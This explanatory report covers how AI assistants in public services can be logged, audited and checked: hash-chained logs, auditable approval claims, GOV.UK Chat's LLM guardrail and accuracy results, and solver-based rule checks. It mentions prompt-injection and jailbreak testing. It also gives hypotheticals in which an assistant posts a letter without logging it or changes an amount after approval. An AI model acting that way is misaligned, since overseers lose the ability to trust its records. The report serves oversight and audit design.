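The researchers tested Aegis on 48 attacks they had selected, including hidden instructions planted in text, unauthorised use of tools and attempts to extract data, and it blocked them all. It raised false alarms on six (1.2%) of 500 harmless calls, such as database lookups and file reads. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. Users would not notice these delays because a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond.

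The delay figure is more convincing than the attack figure. Aegis caught all 48 attacks, but they were hand-picked, which makes them weaker evidence than a random sample. Even with a random sample of that size, a perfect score would be compatible with Aegis missing about 6% of attacks. At a false alarm rate of 1.2%, an office whose assistant made 10,000 calls a day would get about 120 false alarms a day, and staff would have to clear some of them. The test measured security and did not check whether letters applied the benefit rules correctly.

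Shaw measured a larger overhead because the system in that study waits for the database to save each decision before it answers. At low load, saving took about 45% of the server's time per decision. Across five runs on one laptop, a single customer's chain handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second (range 19.4 to 63.9) while answering 99% of requests within half a second. Entries in a chain have to queue because each needs the code of the one before. Separate chains for four customers together handled about 3.1 times as many decisions.

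These limits are well above what most public services need. The test version of the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot gave 1.5 million answers in five months, or about one every nine seconds. At ten log entries per answer, that would average roughly one entry per second. Traffic in filing season is presumably much heavier, but the limits leave a lot of room for it.

The entries themselves also take up little space. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) measured 512 bytes per entry with full integrity protection and 272 bytes without, and about 48 microseconds of added delay. At 10,000 answers a day and ten entries each, the protected log would grow by about 51 megabytes a day. Drafts and retrieved passages would take up more space, and a second record would add to the total. Dai and colleagues' ledger needed at least 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, and 2.78 times in the form they stored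 it.

It is harder to decide what the assistant should do when the log is unavailable. The product Shaw tested can refuse the call or, by default, let it run and leave a marker in a local file. A benefits office might reasonably accept the default for questions about opening hours, but hold back letters and payments until the log is working again.

### Making "an officer approves every letter" checkable

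Even a good log does not settle exactly what the office is claiming. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim can be checked only if it specifies, before anyone looks at the evidence, the policy, the scope, the records, who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but Zhao points out that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

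Zhao's example is a firm that claims a person approves every external email. The benefits office could rewrite its own claim in the same way. All the details here are invented.

| Element | The office's entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Rule L-4, version 2: before a decision letter goes out, a signed-in officer must approve it in the case system, and the approval must name the recipient and the fingerprint of the letter |
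| Scope | Every decision letter that the assistant drafted and the office posted in April 2026 |
| Records and their writers | The assistant log, written by the assistant's software; the approval register, written by the case system, which another team runs; the posting log, written by the contractor that mails every letter |
| Decision rule | The claim is supported, contradicted or undecidable, as defined below |

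The claim is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured every letter in scope and that each letter met the rule. It is *contradicted* if the records show that any letter in scope broke the rule. If the breach is a missing approval, the register must also be complete for the period when someone could have given that approval. In all other cases the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

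The auditor then compares the three records for each letter. Four invented examples show how the findings can differ:

| Letter | Assistant log | Approval register | Posting log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Drafted 7 April, 10:02; refers to approval A-88 | A-88: officer 14, 10:20, for R. Moss, fingerprint 9f2c | 7 April, 15:00, to R. Moss, fingerprint 9f2c | Meets the rule |
| 102 | Drafted 9 April, 11:31; "Approve" click under officer 14's account, 11:32 | Complete for 9 April; no approval for this letter | 9 April, 15:00, to T. Vale, fingerprint 41ab | Breaks the rule |
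| 103 | Drafted 16 April, 09:15; no approval number | All entries for 16 April lost in a server move | 16 April, 15:00, to J. Finch, fingerprint c7d0 | Undecidable |
| 104 | No entry | No matching approval | 21 April, 15:00, from an account that the assistant shares with staff | Undecidable |

Letter 102 alone contradicts the claim for April. Without it, the claim would be undecidable because of letters 103 and 104. For a verdict of "supported", the office would have to match each of the assistant's decision letters in the posting log to a valid approval.

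The auditor should not report letter 103 as a breach, because an officer may have approved it before the entries disappeared. The auditor should report the lost register as a separate failure of record keeping. The assistant may have sent letter 104 without logging it, or a member of staff may have written it. A separate posting account for the assistant would remove that doubt in future.

Rewriting the claim also narrows it. The rule covers only decision letters, not reminders or requests for documents. Even if the office gets a verdict of "supported", it can't honestly tell the public that an officer approves *every* letter.

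### A logged click and an approval of a specific letter

The assistant log does not prove that officer 14 approved the final text of letter 102, although the office might cite the click logged under the officer's account. The assistant's own software wrote that entry, and the entry does not record which text was on the screen. If the assistant had changed the weekly payment from 84 to 48 after the click, the entry would look the same.

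The approval of letter 101 can be matched to a particular letter because the case system recorded the recipient and the letter's fingerprint, and the contractor calculated the fingerprint again before posting. If anyone had changed the amount in between, the two fingerprints would not match. Zhao also recommends making this comparison before delivery, so that no unapproved letter is sent.

Zhao takes this distinction from a draft internet standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The draft states that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a permission from a separate server. It began as the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which a working group adopted and then replaced with a renamed draft, so it is not yet a settled standard. *Assembly Required*, an article from IDPro, an association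 of digital identity professionals, notes that the draft identifies mid-task approval as a gap that needs new work. An officer who approves a letter between drafting and posting gives this kind of approval.

Zhao also proves that the assistant's log alone can never support the claim. The assistant could send three letters in April, all with approval, or it could also send a fourth without approval and leave it out of the log. The log would be identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log would have to give the same verdict. "Supported" would be false in the second case, and "contradicted" would be false in the first. Hash chains and signatures make no difference, because both logs would pass verification.

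The proof assumes that the records from outside the assistant's team are accurate. But a mail contractor can scan a letter twice or miss one, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but may not be a breach.

An auditor who can't check every letter will want to take a sample, though Zhao doesn't discuss sampling. The sample should come from the posting log, because a sample from the assistant log would miss any letter that was never recorded there. Suppose the office posted 10,000 letters and the auditor finds valid approvals for all 300 in a random sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 1% of the letters, or 100, could still lack approval. The result would justify a claim that officers approve at least 99% of letters, but not that they approve all of them.

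### What the approval record can't settle

Both frameworks suit rules that a program can check against recorded fields, such as who approved a letter, when they approved it, and which version they approved. A rule that the letter must explain the refusal clearly needs a different kind of check, because it depends on what the text means. Nian and colleagues list rules that depend on meaning as an open problem.

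The record also cannot show what the approver understood. For letter 101, it shows that someone signed in as officer 14 approved a specific text at 10:20, but not whether that person read all of it.

Zhao's policy allows one approval to cover a batch of documents, on the grounds that approving every action separately may encourage automation bias. Zhao's example is a batch of documents for a single recipient. That reasoning is less convincing for a benefits office, where each letter depends on a different person's hours and savings. An officer could approve 200 refusals at once, with every fingerprint recorded, and the office would still comply with a policy that allowed batch approval. If the office wants officers to judge each case individually, its policy has to require a separate approval for each letter.

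The practical evidence for these proposals is thin. Zhao's email case is a teaching example with constructed records, and Zhao has not tested the method. Zhao says a proper test would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some fields or whole logs, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict. Zhao co-wrote both the framework paper, with Nian and colleagues, and the paper that introduced Aegis, so the theory and the runtime test come from overlapping groups of researchers. Shaw and Dai et al., who are outside that group, provide separate evidence that an intact chain can be incomplete. None of these researchers worked with a public service.

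### Approving a model and approving a letter

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail for answering a different set of questions. Their software collects events from training, testing, deployment and monitoring, and stores them in a hash chain. It also stores human decisions in the chain as approvals, waivers that permit exceptions to the usual controls, or attestations that a requirement has been met. Each entry for a decision records who made it, why, what it covers and under what conditions.

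Suppose the refusal letter applied the old 16-hour limit in April. This trail could show which version of the assistant was live, which guidance it searched, who approved the release, and whether anyone had waived a test. It would probably not show whether an officer approved that particular letter, because the approvals in the design cover datasets, model versions and rollouts. Nian and colleagues similarly criticise the list of events for leaving out retries, tool calls and approvals during a task.

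The two designs also treat text differently. To protect privacy, Ojewale and colleagues prefer hashes and short summaries to full questions and answers. If the woman brings in her letter, the office can calculate its hash and check it against the log. But nobody can turn a hash back into text, so if she has thrown the letter away and the office kept only the hash, the letter's contents are lost.

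Shaw's experiment shows that a chain can lose its newest entries and still pass, so Ojewale and colleagues claim too much when they write that an auditor can replay it to confirm that nobody has "altered or truncated" the log. They suggest depositing codes with an outside timestamping service, which would limit the gap to entries logged since the last deposit. That gap can still be large, since up to several hundred entries at a time in Shaw's exports had no such protection yet.

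An office could combine the two designs. If the log entry for each letter points to the version of the assistant that drafted it, a reviewer can trace the woman's refusal to the person who approved that version for use. Ojewale and colleagues also allow for stricter profiles, such as one that requires an approval before any deployment. A benefits office could likewise require an approval that matches a letter's fingerprint before it posts the letter.

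## GOV.UK Chat and its automated check before an answer is shown

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's AI assistant, uses a language model to check each draft answer, and the user sees the answer only if it passes. No officer approves it. The assistant gives information based on GOV.UK, the government's main website, and makes no decisions. The Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, an algorithmic transparency record published in October 2025 under the initials of its parent department, describes the system in detail. British public bodies use this standard form to disclose how a tool works and what could go wrong.

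### From question to answer

The record's example question is "How do I apply for a UTR?", meaning the number that identifies a taxpayer. Software first scans the text for common formats of personal data. For instance, it treats 16 digits in a row as a bank card number and text with an @ sign in the middle as an email address. If it finds a match, it rejects the question and tells the user. Otherwise it stores the question in a database. The log therefore seems to leave out rejected questions, which protects users but makes it hard to check later whether the filter rejected harmless ones.

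Pattern matching works poorly on details with no fixed format, such as names or illnesses, and people do volunteer them. One reader asked for help with a visa in a public comment under *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the Government Digital Service post that announced the launch. The comment included a name and what appear to be passport and application numbers, which someone later blanked out. According to the Government Digital Service's privacy notice for the assistant, *GOV.UK Chat*, the system processes any personal data that its filters miss.

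An LLM also screens for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the assistant into a harmful or inappropriate answer. It then classifies the question. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the model picks from a fixed set of responses, depending on whether the user has sent a greeting, asked for advice or asked something that published guidance can answer. If the question is ambiguous, the assistant can ask the user to clarify.

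For a question it can answer, the system searches an index of GOV.UK content. The website has more than 700,000 pages, but the team removes the types of document most likely to contain personal data, which leaves about 100,000. Software splits these at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. The search compares meanings rather than exact words, then weights the results to favour more current and relevant types of document. When a department publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends the new version to the index, so a correction should reach the assistant quickly.

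In the version the record describes, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, then drafted the answer. Its instructions are to use only the supplied passages and ignore its training data. A model can't switch off what it learned in training, so this instruction can't guarantee that the answer draws only on those passages. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the model should give a partial answer.

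Finally, another LLM call checks the draft. If the draft passes, the user sees it with links to the pages behind it.

### What the check looks for

The checking model compares the draft with a numbered set of rules and returns either a pass or the numbers of the rules the draft broke, such as 3 and 4. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a guide for developers last updated in April 2026, gives three examples of forbidden content: personal data, advice on anything illegal, and political rhetoric. The transparency record also lists language, tone and quality among the things checked.

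None of these examples tests whether the answer is factually right. A draft that gives last year's income limit could still pass if it is polite, neutral and free of personal data. The rule about illegal advice might have stopped MyCity's answer that employers can take workers' tips, but only if the checking model had flagged it as illegal. Checks that run an answer through coded legal rules work differently.

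Outsiders can't see the full list of rules. The Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the program's logic is public but the instructions to the models are private. The team's tests showed that publishing the instructions would give an attacker a significant advantage, and some of the instructions contain inflammatory examples of what the assistant must not write. Both are reasonable grounds for withholding the rules from the public, but an independent auditor would still need to read the rules.

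The single check dates from July 2024, when the team was preparing its first large pilot. Red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, had exposed problems that the team did not think better instructions could fix. The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) records that one option was a separate LLM call for each rule, which would have been more transparent and flexible but slower and more expensive. The team chose one call covering all the rules, partly to meet the pilot's deadline, and accepted the risk that such complex instructions would fail.

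The team worried most about false alarms, which would block good answers. It considered missed violations acceptable in a closed pilot, but that would be harder to defend now that the assistant is public. The team has since changed the model and developed the checks further with content designers, red teams and lawyers, but the published descriptions include neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate.

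A numbered verdict also leaves out the reason for a failure. The developer guide suggests pasting the instructions into Anthropic's testing tool and asking the model to explain its response. The explanation may help a developer fix a fault, but like any stated reasoning, it is weak evidence of how the model reached its verdict.

### What the service keeps

The service stores questions, answers and "the details of the individual LLM responses" for 12 months in an encrypted database. Members of the AI team who monitor and analyse the answers can read this data with permission, and the administration system logs their access. If the stored details include withheld drafts and the rules they broke, an auditor could see how often the check withheld a draft and whether it was right to do so.

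The developers' glossary in the Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat* defines a source as a reference to the passage that supported an answer. An auditor should confirm that the database also keeps the passage's wording.

Anthropic has no access to the conversations, because its models run in Amazon cloud accounts that the Government Digital Service controls. This is good for privacy, but it leaves an auditor with no supplier's copies to compare with the service's own log. Dai and colleagues had such copies in their experiments.

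The Government Digital Service (2025) recommends that users clear their conversation before changing the subject, because the assistant uses earlier messages as context. Users who do this can no longer see the old answers, but the server copy remains for the rest of the 12 months, and they can ask for a copy of their personal data. Twelve months is much longer than MyCity's 30 days, but it may still be too short for tax questions. Someone who asks in May 2026 which expenses are deductible may not have to file the return for that tax year until January 2028, eight months after the service has deleted the answer.

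### The user as the human reviewer

Under "Human review", the transparency record describes the user's role: the user sees which pages informed the answer and is encouraged to check them. No official reads the answer before the user sees it, whereas a supervisor does so with Caddy, another British assistant. Staff review some conversations afterwards, including ones that automated monitoring flags.

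Users often can't easily check the answer themselves. Someone who asks whether they qualify for a benefit probably doesn't know the conditions, so they won't notice if the answer leaves one out. They would have to read the linked page, which the assistant is supposed to save them from doing. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that users appreciated the features for double-checking answers, but it doesn't report how many users opened the links.

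In the app, three introductory screens explain what the assistant is for, that AI can make mistakes, and how the service uses conversation data. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) calls the risk of inaccuracy "small", which understates it, since about one answer in ten fails the team's own accuracy standard.

### How experts and language models score answers

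The team uses six criteria to measure quality, separately from the check that can withhold a draft. The table shows how the criteria apply to the housing supplement example.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the retrieved content | It adds a processing time that no passage mentions |
| Relevance and answer rate | It addresses the question, and the assistant handles out-of-scope questions correctly | It explains appeals to someone who asked about eligibility |
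| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK | It gives the old 16-hour limit |
| Factual completeness | It includes all necessary details | It leaves out the savings limit |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | The same question gets a yes in the morning and a no in the afternoon |
| Reputational safety | It avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content | It criticises the minister who changed the limit |

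Content designers and subject experts from several departments score some answers by hand. They count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Other scores come from an LLM judge, a model that scores another model's answers. The judge is much cheaper than expert review, so the team can rerun the tests whenever it changes the system.

For some tests, the judge compares the answer with an ideal answer prepared in advance. Factual precision is the share of the assistant's facts that match the ideal answer, and factual recall is the share of the ideal answer's facts that the assistant included. If the ideal answer has five facts and the assistant gives four, three of which match, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Both figures depend on the ideal answer being right, and using Canada's phone staff as a benchmark had the same problem.

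A different measure, faithfulness, compares the answer with the retrieved passages. A developer, chaecramb (2025), in *Add faithfulness metric*, added it to the project's public code. The judge lists the facts in the passages and the claims in the answer, then marks each claim "yes", "no" or "idk" (I don't know). The score is:

faithfulness = (claims marked "yes" + claims marked "idk") ÷ all claims

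If the passages support six of ten claims, contradict one and don't mention the other three, the answer scores 90%. The measure therefore detects contradictions but not unsupported claims. A model could make up a deadline without lowering its score, as long as no passage gave a different one.

A bug in a test command from January 2026 shows why people need to look at the evidence behind an automated score. In one test, the assistant made ten claims about applying for a passport, but the command failed to pass any of the sources to the judge. The judge still gave the answer a perfect score, with the explanation that it "fully aligns with the retrieval context". After the team had accepted the code, a colleague found that the command looked for the sources in the database but had never saved them there. The bug dates from after both pilots, and there is no sign that it affected the published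 accuracy figures.

The judge in that test was an OpenAI model. According to the Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat-evaluation*, the team's evaluation tool can use Amazon's Nova models. Using another company's model to mark Claude's answers makes the two models less likely to share mistakes, though they may have learned some of the same errors from similar training text.

### Results from the pilots

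The team tested the assistant on the website and later in the app:

| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Review of answers | 1,084 question and answer pairs, scored by hand | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest, cutting the failure rate by more than half. The team credits its data scientists and better underlying models. It also reports that the assistant answers 88% of in-scope questions and is more accurate on government questions than widely used consumer assistants. The announcement does not name those assistants or give their scores. Canada's auditors found that Charlie was less accurate than such assistants, though they asked only six questions.

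A member of the House of Lords had asked about accuracy in February 2026. The minister's reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentioned user testing and "independent evaluation" but gave no figure. The team published the 90% figure a week later.

In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. The team analysed 45 responses, so these percentages match 33 and 29 people. With a sample that small, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, even if the respondents were representative.

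The pilots also recorded 508 jailbreak attempts, and the assistant resisted them all. If future attacks resembled these, their success rate would probably be below 0.6%. But attackers change their methods, and the count would miss any successful attack that nobody recognised. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found the assistant resilient overall but pointed out that nobody can guarantee it will resist every attempt.

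### What 90% accuracy means for 10,000 questions

At 90% accuracy, about 1,000 of every 10,000 answers would fall short of the team's standard. The assistant also leaves some questions unanswered. Out of 10,000 in-scope questions, it would answer 8,800, about 7,920 of them accurately and 880 not. The users who asked the other 1,200 would have to look elsewhere. Overall, about 79% of questions would get an accurate answer.

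The team explains that an "inaccurate" answer often covers some parts of a question but not others, so the 880 people would not necessarily all be told something false. Some omissions are harmless, but others, such as a missing savings limit, could lead someone to make a hopeless claim. Without separate figures for false and incomplete answers, readers cannot tell how much harm the 10% represents.

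Average accuracy may also change with the mix of questions. Suppose, using invented figures, that accuracy is 80% on tax and benefits and 95% on everything else. If a third of questions concern tax and benefits, the average is 90%. If two thirds do, it falls to 85%, even though accuracy within each group hasn't changed. Tax, driving and transport, and benefits were the most popular subjects after the public release, but the team has not published accuracy by subject. It did report "the same level of performance" in the first weeks of public use as in the app pilot, which is some reassurance.

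Errors may also cluster around particular questions. If one common question accounted for 5% of traffic and the assistant always got it wrong, that question would produce 500 of the 1,000 errors in 10,000 answers. Correcting that one answer could then halve the error rate. An auditor would therefore want a list of the failed questions as well as the error rate.

### Why the answer appears all at once

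Answers took an average of 10.7 seconds in testing. Many chatbots make the wait feel shorter by streaming (showing the text as the model writes it). The team tested four speeds and three ways of presenting answers with 144 people, who were more satisfied when answers appeared faster. Streaming also tested well, but the team expects it to require a substantial redesign of the safety checks.

The current check needs the complete draft, which makes it difficult to stream answers. Suppose the first three sentences of an answer explain a benefit correctly and the fourth attacks a political party. At present, the check can withhold the whole draft. With streaming, the user would read the first three sentences before the model wrote the fourth, and possibly the fourth before the check finished. The service could delete the text, but the user would already have seen it.

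One option is to hold back each sentence until it passes, but this would need more model calls and could miss sentences that are misleading only when read together. Umbraco, which makes software for running websites, runs pattern checks while the text is streaming and LLM checks after it is complete. A service that did the same could catch a phone number early, but would catch political rhetoric only at the end. Streaming would also complicate the log, which would have to include any text shown before the service withdrew it.

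The team could instead speed up the models or shorten the check. It has not published how much of the 10.7 seconds the check takes, so it is unclear how much time either change would save. Speed matters because people compare the service with ordinary search, but acting on a bad answer about benefits harms a user more than waiting ten seconds.

### The public release

The assistant became available in the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched on 14 May. In the seven weeks between, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions. Trendall reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) that the app had 563,000 registered users in May, and that users have to sign in and opt in to use the assistant.

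The assistant is taking longer to reach the website, where many more people look for guidance. The Government Digital Service (2025) planned to make it widely available there after the app release. In March 2026 the team expected to start testing how to do this later in the year, and in May it still said it planned to "explore" the idea. At the start of September, the Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) still described the assistant as experimental and available in the app.

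The transparency record was out of date after the release. In June 2026 it still described a four-week test for at most 2,000 people, after which the team would remove access. It also named one exact version of Claude, but the team had built the system to allow switching to newer models, so the record was not a reliable guide to which model answered a question that month.

The record is still more informative than anything New York published about how MyCity works. It is also a standard form, so readers can compare it with others, such as the Department for Business and Trade's *DBT*, which covers a chatbot for exporters and other businesses. But the record doesn't answer the main question, which is how accurate GOV.UK Chat is. Under "Model performance", the Government Digital Service describes its tests at length but gives no accuracy figure.

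### The planned assistant for job seekers

The government is also working with Anthropic on an assistant that would do more than answer questions. Tarre (2026) reported in January, in *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK*, that it would help people find work, training and government support, and guide them through official processes. It would remember earlier conversations, but users could control what it remembered and opt out. Anthropic's engineers would work alongside civil servants so that the government could eventually run the system on its own.

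The published plan covers memory and data protection, but not what the assistant will log or which steps someone must confirm. In May 2026 the Chat team still described its own work on agents, which would carry out tasks for users, as experimental.

The missing log design matters more when an assistant has memory. Suppose the assistant remembers that a user can't work evenings and leaves evening jobs out of its suggestions. If the user later deletes that memory, a reviewer could explain the suggestions only if the log had kept a copy of it. The service would then have to tell users, as GOV.UK Chat's privacy notice does, that clearing something from view doesn't immediately delete it from the server.

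User confirmation becomes important once the assistant can act. A user might let it open a training page without asking, but would expect to approve an application before it went to an employer or a benefits office. A check for tone and political content wouldn't catch a wrong start date in that application.

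## Checking answers against written rules by machine

Software can catch a wrong start date or an out-of-date income limit only by comparing the draft with the rule itself. An agency can use a stricter method than GOV.UK Chat's LLM check. It can send only answers that staff have approved in advance, or it can translate the policy and the draft into formal logic and run a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. It can also leave the decision to a rule engine, ordinary software that applies coded rules, and use the LLM only to collect the facts and phrase the outcome.

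### Answers approved in advance

An assistant limited to pre-approved answers matches each question to a stored reply and can't write anything new. The rule-based version of Canada's Charlie probably worked this way. The log can be short, since the question, the reply's number and version, and the approver's name are enough to reconstruct what happened.

The assistant can still pick the wrong stored reply, and the safest replies tend to be general. "You can claim if you work fewer than 18 hours a week and your savings are below the limit" is correct for everyone, but each reader has to work out whether they qualify. "Yes, you can claim" would be more helpful to someone who qualifies, but wrong for someone who doesn't.

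Amazon's cloud business, AWS, similarly advises customers in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* to consider saving money by storing the results of its logic-based checks and reusing them for "identical or similar queries". Reuse seems fine for identical questions, as long as the agency deletes the stored results whenever a rule changes. It is riskier for similar questions, because "I work 16 hours" and "I work 18 hours" differ by one digit but need opposite answers.

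The main drawback is limited coverage. Staff have to write and maintain every reply, so unusual questions go unanswered. If an office's 300 replies covered 80% of its questions (invented figures), it would have to send the other 20% elsewhere. GOV.UK Chat, which generates its own answers, leaves 12% of in-scope questions unanswered.

### One claim through a solver and a rule engine

Suppose that from April, a claimant for the housing supplement must work fewer than 18 hours a week, have savings below 10,000, and pay rent on her home. A woman writes that she works 16 hours a week, rents her flat, and has 12,000 in savings. The LLM drafts the reply "Yes, you can claim, because you work fewer than 18 hours a week and rent your home." The draft ignores the savings rule, which makes her ineligible.

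For the solver, the agency translates the policy once, beforehand:

eligible ⇔ (hours < 18) ∧ (savings < 10,000) ∧ rents

Here ⇔ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and". An LLM then translates the woman's facts and the draft's claim that she is eligible. The rules, the facts and the claim can't all be true, because 12,000 is not below 10,000, so the solver reports the claim as false.

In the rule engine design, the LLM fills in three values, the engine alone determines eligibility by testing each rule, and the LLM writes a reply from the result.

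| Part of the trace | Solver checks the draft | Rule engine computes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | hours = 16, savings = 12,000, rents = true | The same three values |
| Claim under test | eligible = true | None |
| Reasoning | Facts, rules and claim conflict at the savings rule | Hours rule met; savings rule failed; rent rule met |
| Result | Draft invalid | Not eligible |
| Next step | Block the draft or have the LLM rewrite it | LLM explains the refusal |

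The engine's trace covers the whole decision, while the solver's trace shows only what was wrong with one draft. But the engine doesn't control the final wording. The LLM could still write "you can claim" when the engine's result is the opposite, so the service should either compare the reply with that result or use a template for the sentence that states the outcome.

A solver can also return verdicts other than true and false. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, define four that apply when the translation succeeds:

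| Verdict | Meaning | Housing example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and facts prove the claim | She has 9,000 in savings, and the draft says she can claim |
| Invalid | The rules and facts disprove the claim | She has 12,000 in savings, and the draft says she can claim |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | She never mentioned her savings |
| Impossible | The facts contradict the rules | She says she qualifies with 12,000 in savings |

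Three more verdicts cover failures of translation: the text is too long, the translations disagree, or the policy's vocabulary can't express it.

Their own example is a park with a low-season fee, a senior discount, and credits that are sold below face value but reduce the discount. A senior with $35.40 asked whether she could get in. A chatbot said no, and when An and colleagues asked two Claude models to check that answer, both agreed with it. The solver found that she could get in by buying $15 of credits for $9, which would bring the total down to $35.34, including tax. Solvers are good at problems like this, where several clear rules interact.

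### What Amazon's check lets through and holds back

An and colleagues built Automated Reasoning checks, a service that AWS sells. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow defined rules. The guarantee holds for the solver's step from formulas to verdict, but LLMs translate the policy and the answer into those formulas and can make mistakes. To reduce the risk, three LLMs translate each answer separately, and by default the service gives a verdict only if all three translations agree in meaning.

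The researchers tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, using machine-translated policies that nobody had corrected. The answer was right in 377 pairs. In most of the others, the researchers had deliberately made it wrong, for instance by removing a necessary condition. They ran each pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. The service approved 169 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

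An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness" because only 10 of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. A check that rejected everything would score 100% on this measure, and they acknowledge that it rewards abstention. Of the 179 answers the service approved, 5.6% were wrong, and the service approved only 14.9% of the right answers.

The next table shows the trade-off for a realistic mix of drafts. It applies the test's error rates to 10,000 drafts, of which 90% are right, as in GOV.UK Chat's latest benchmark. The figures are rounded estimates and assume that the error rates would hold in a live service.

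| Check | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Drafts withheld | Wrong share of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 10% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistency across repeated answers | 7,770 | 210 | 2,020 | 2.6% |
| One LLM judge with extended reasoning | 4,950 | 90 | 4,960 | 1.7% |
| Solver, no cross-check of translations | 2,520 | 50 | 7,430 | 1.9% |
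| Solver, three translations must agree | 1,340 | 20 | 8,640 | 1.3% |

Moving from the LLM judge to the strictest solver setting would stop about 70 more wrong answers but also withhold about 3,600 more right ones. That might be worth it for a letter that ends someone's benefit, but it would be hard to justify for general questions unless the agency had staff to answer more than 8,000 referrals.

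An agency can recover some withheld answers by having the LLM revise them using the solver's feedback. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of answers that passed from 9% to 46%. The rewrites were tested with the same check, so the pass rate isn't an independent measure of accuracy. Rewriting often fixed missing conditions, and 69% of drafts that started as "satisfiable" passed within five rounds, usually after one or two. No draft that started as "impossible" passed, since the problem was usually in the coded policy.

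Each check adds an average of 5 to 15 seconds to the time needed to write an answer, which already averages 10.7 seconds for GOV.UK Chat. According to AWS's documentation, the service only reports its findings and doesn't block anything, so the agency's own software has to act on them.

### Benefit and tax rules as code

Rules as code means writing legal or administrative rules as software that can run. The engine that runs the rules may be decades-old technology, but LLMs have made it easier to connect to ordinary language. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) tested LLMs combined with such an engine. An LLM translated each policy into logic once. For each question, another LLM extracted the facts without seeing the full policy, and a solver computed the answer. Using four open models, the study compared this method with giving the LLM the whole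 policy and asking for the answer directly.

| Task | LLM alone: correct | LLM extracts facts, solver decides: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| US income tax | 0–10% | 31% |
| Basketball salary rules | 12–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–97% |

The solver helped most with baggage fees, where the rules are objective and the arithmetic is fiddly. Stronger models would presumably narrow the gap by doing better alone. Combining the LLMs with the solver also gave steadier results when the researchers reworded the tax questions, for example by adding irrelevant detail or a frustrated tone. The combination still got 24% to 29% of them right, while the LLMs alone got none.

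All four models scored 31% on tax when paired with the solver. They shared one translation of the tax rules, so that translation, not the fact-finding, probably limited their scores. An agency could correct the translation once and improve every later answer, but until then the same error would affect every claimant it applied to.

The solver also exposed an ambiguity in the baggage policy. For 94 of 300 questions, it found more than one permissible fee, depending on which bag counted as free, and the researchers told it to pick the lowest. In a benefits office, a choice like that is a policy decision that someone with authority should make and sign.

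In a harder version of the task, the LLM translates the rules afresh for each case. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on US taxes, baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. In one setting, models wrote a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, from the statute and the facts. OpenAI's o3 had the best average score on 35 hard tax calculations, at 44.4%. Giving o3 example programs raised its score on hard baggage cases from 18.5% to 90.8% but cut its tax score to 15.2%, so success in one area of law is weak evidence of success in another.

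Models that wrote code failed to give a usable answer more often than models that answered directly, usually because the program didn't run, but they gave fewer wrong answers. For a public service, a program that doesn't run is better than a wrong answer, because staff can see the failure and take over. In a follow-up, *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) let models look up parts of the statute as they worked. This improved the best results, but weaker models often got worse at calculations.

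*AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, describes four experiments with actual rules for food assistance (SNAP) and Medicaid in seven US states, using ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o. Researchers asked the models eligibility questions, with and without the policy documents, then had them write rules in a template and generate working code. The Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports that converting policy to code worked better when prompts were detailed and the policy logic was simple, that people had to review the output, and that web chatbots sometimes gave wrong information confidently. The models are now old, but the advice to publish policies in a form software can read still makes sense.

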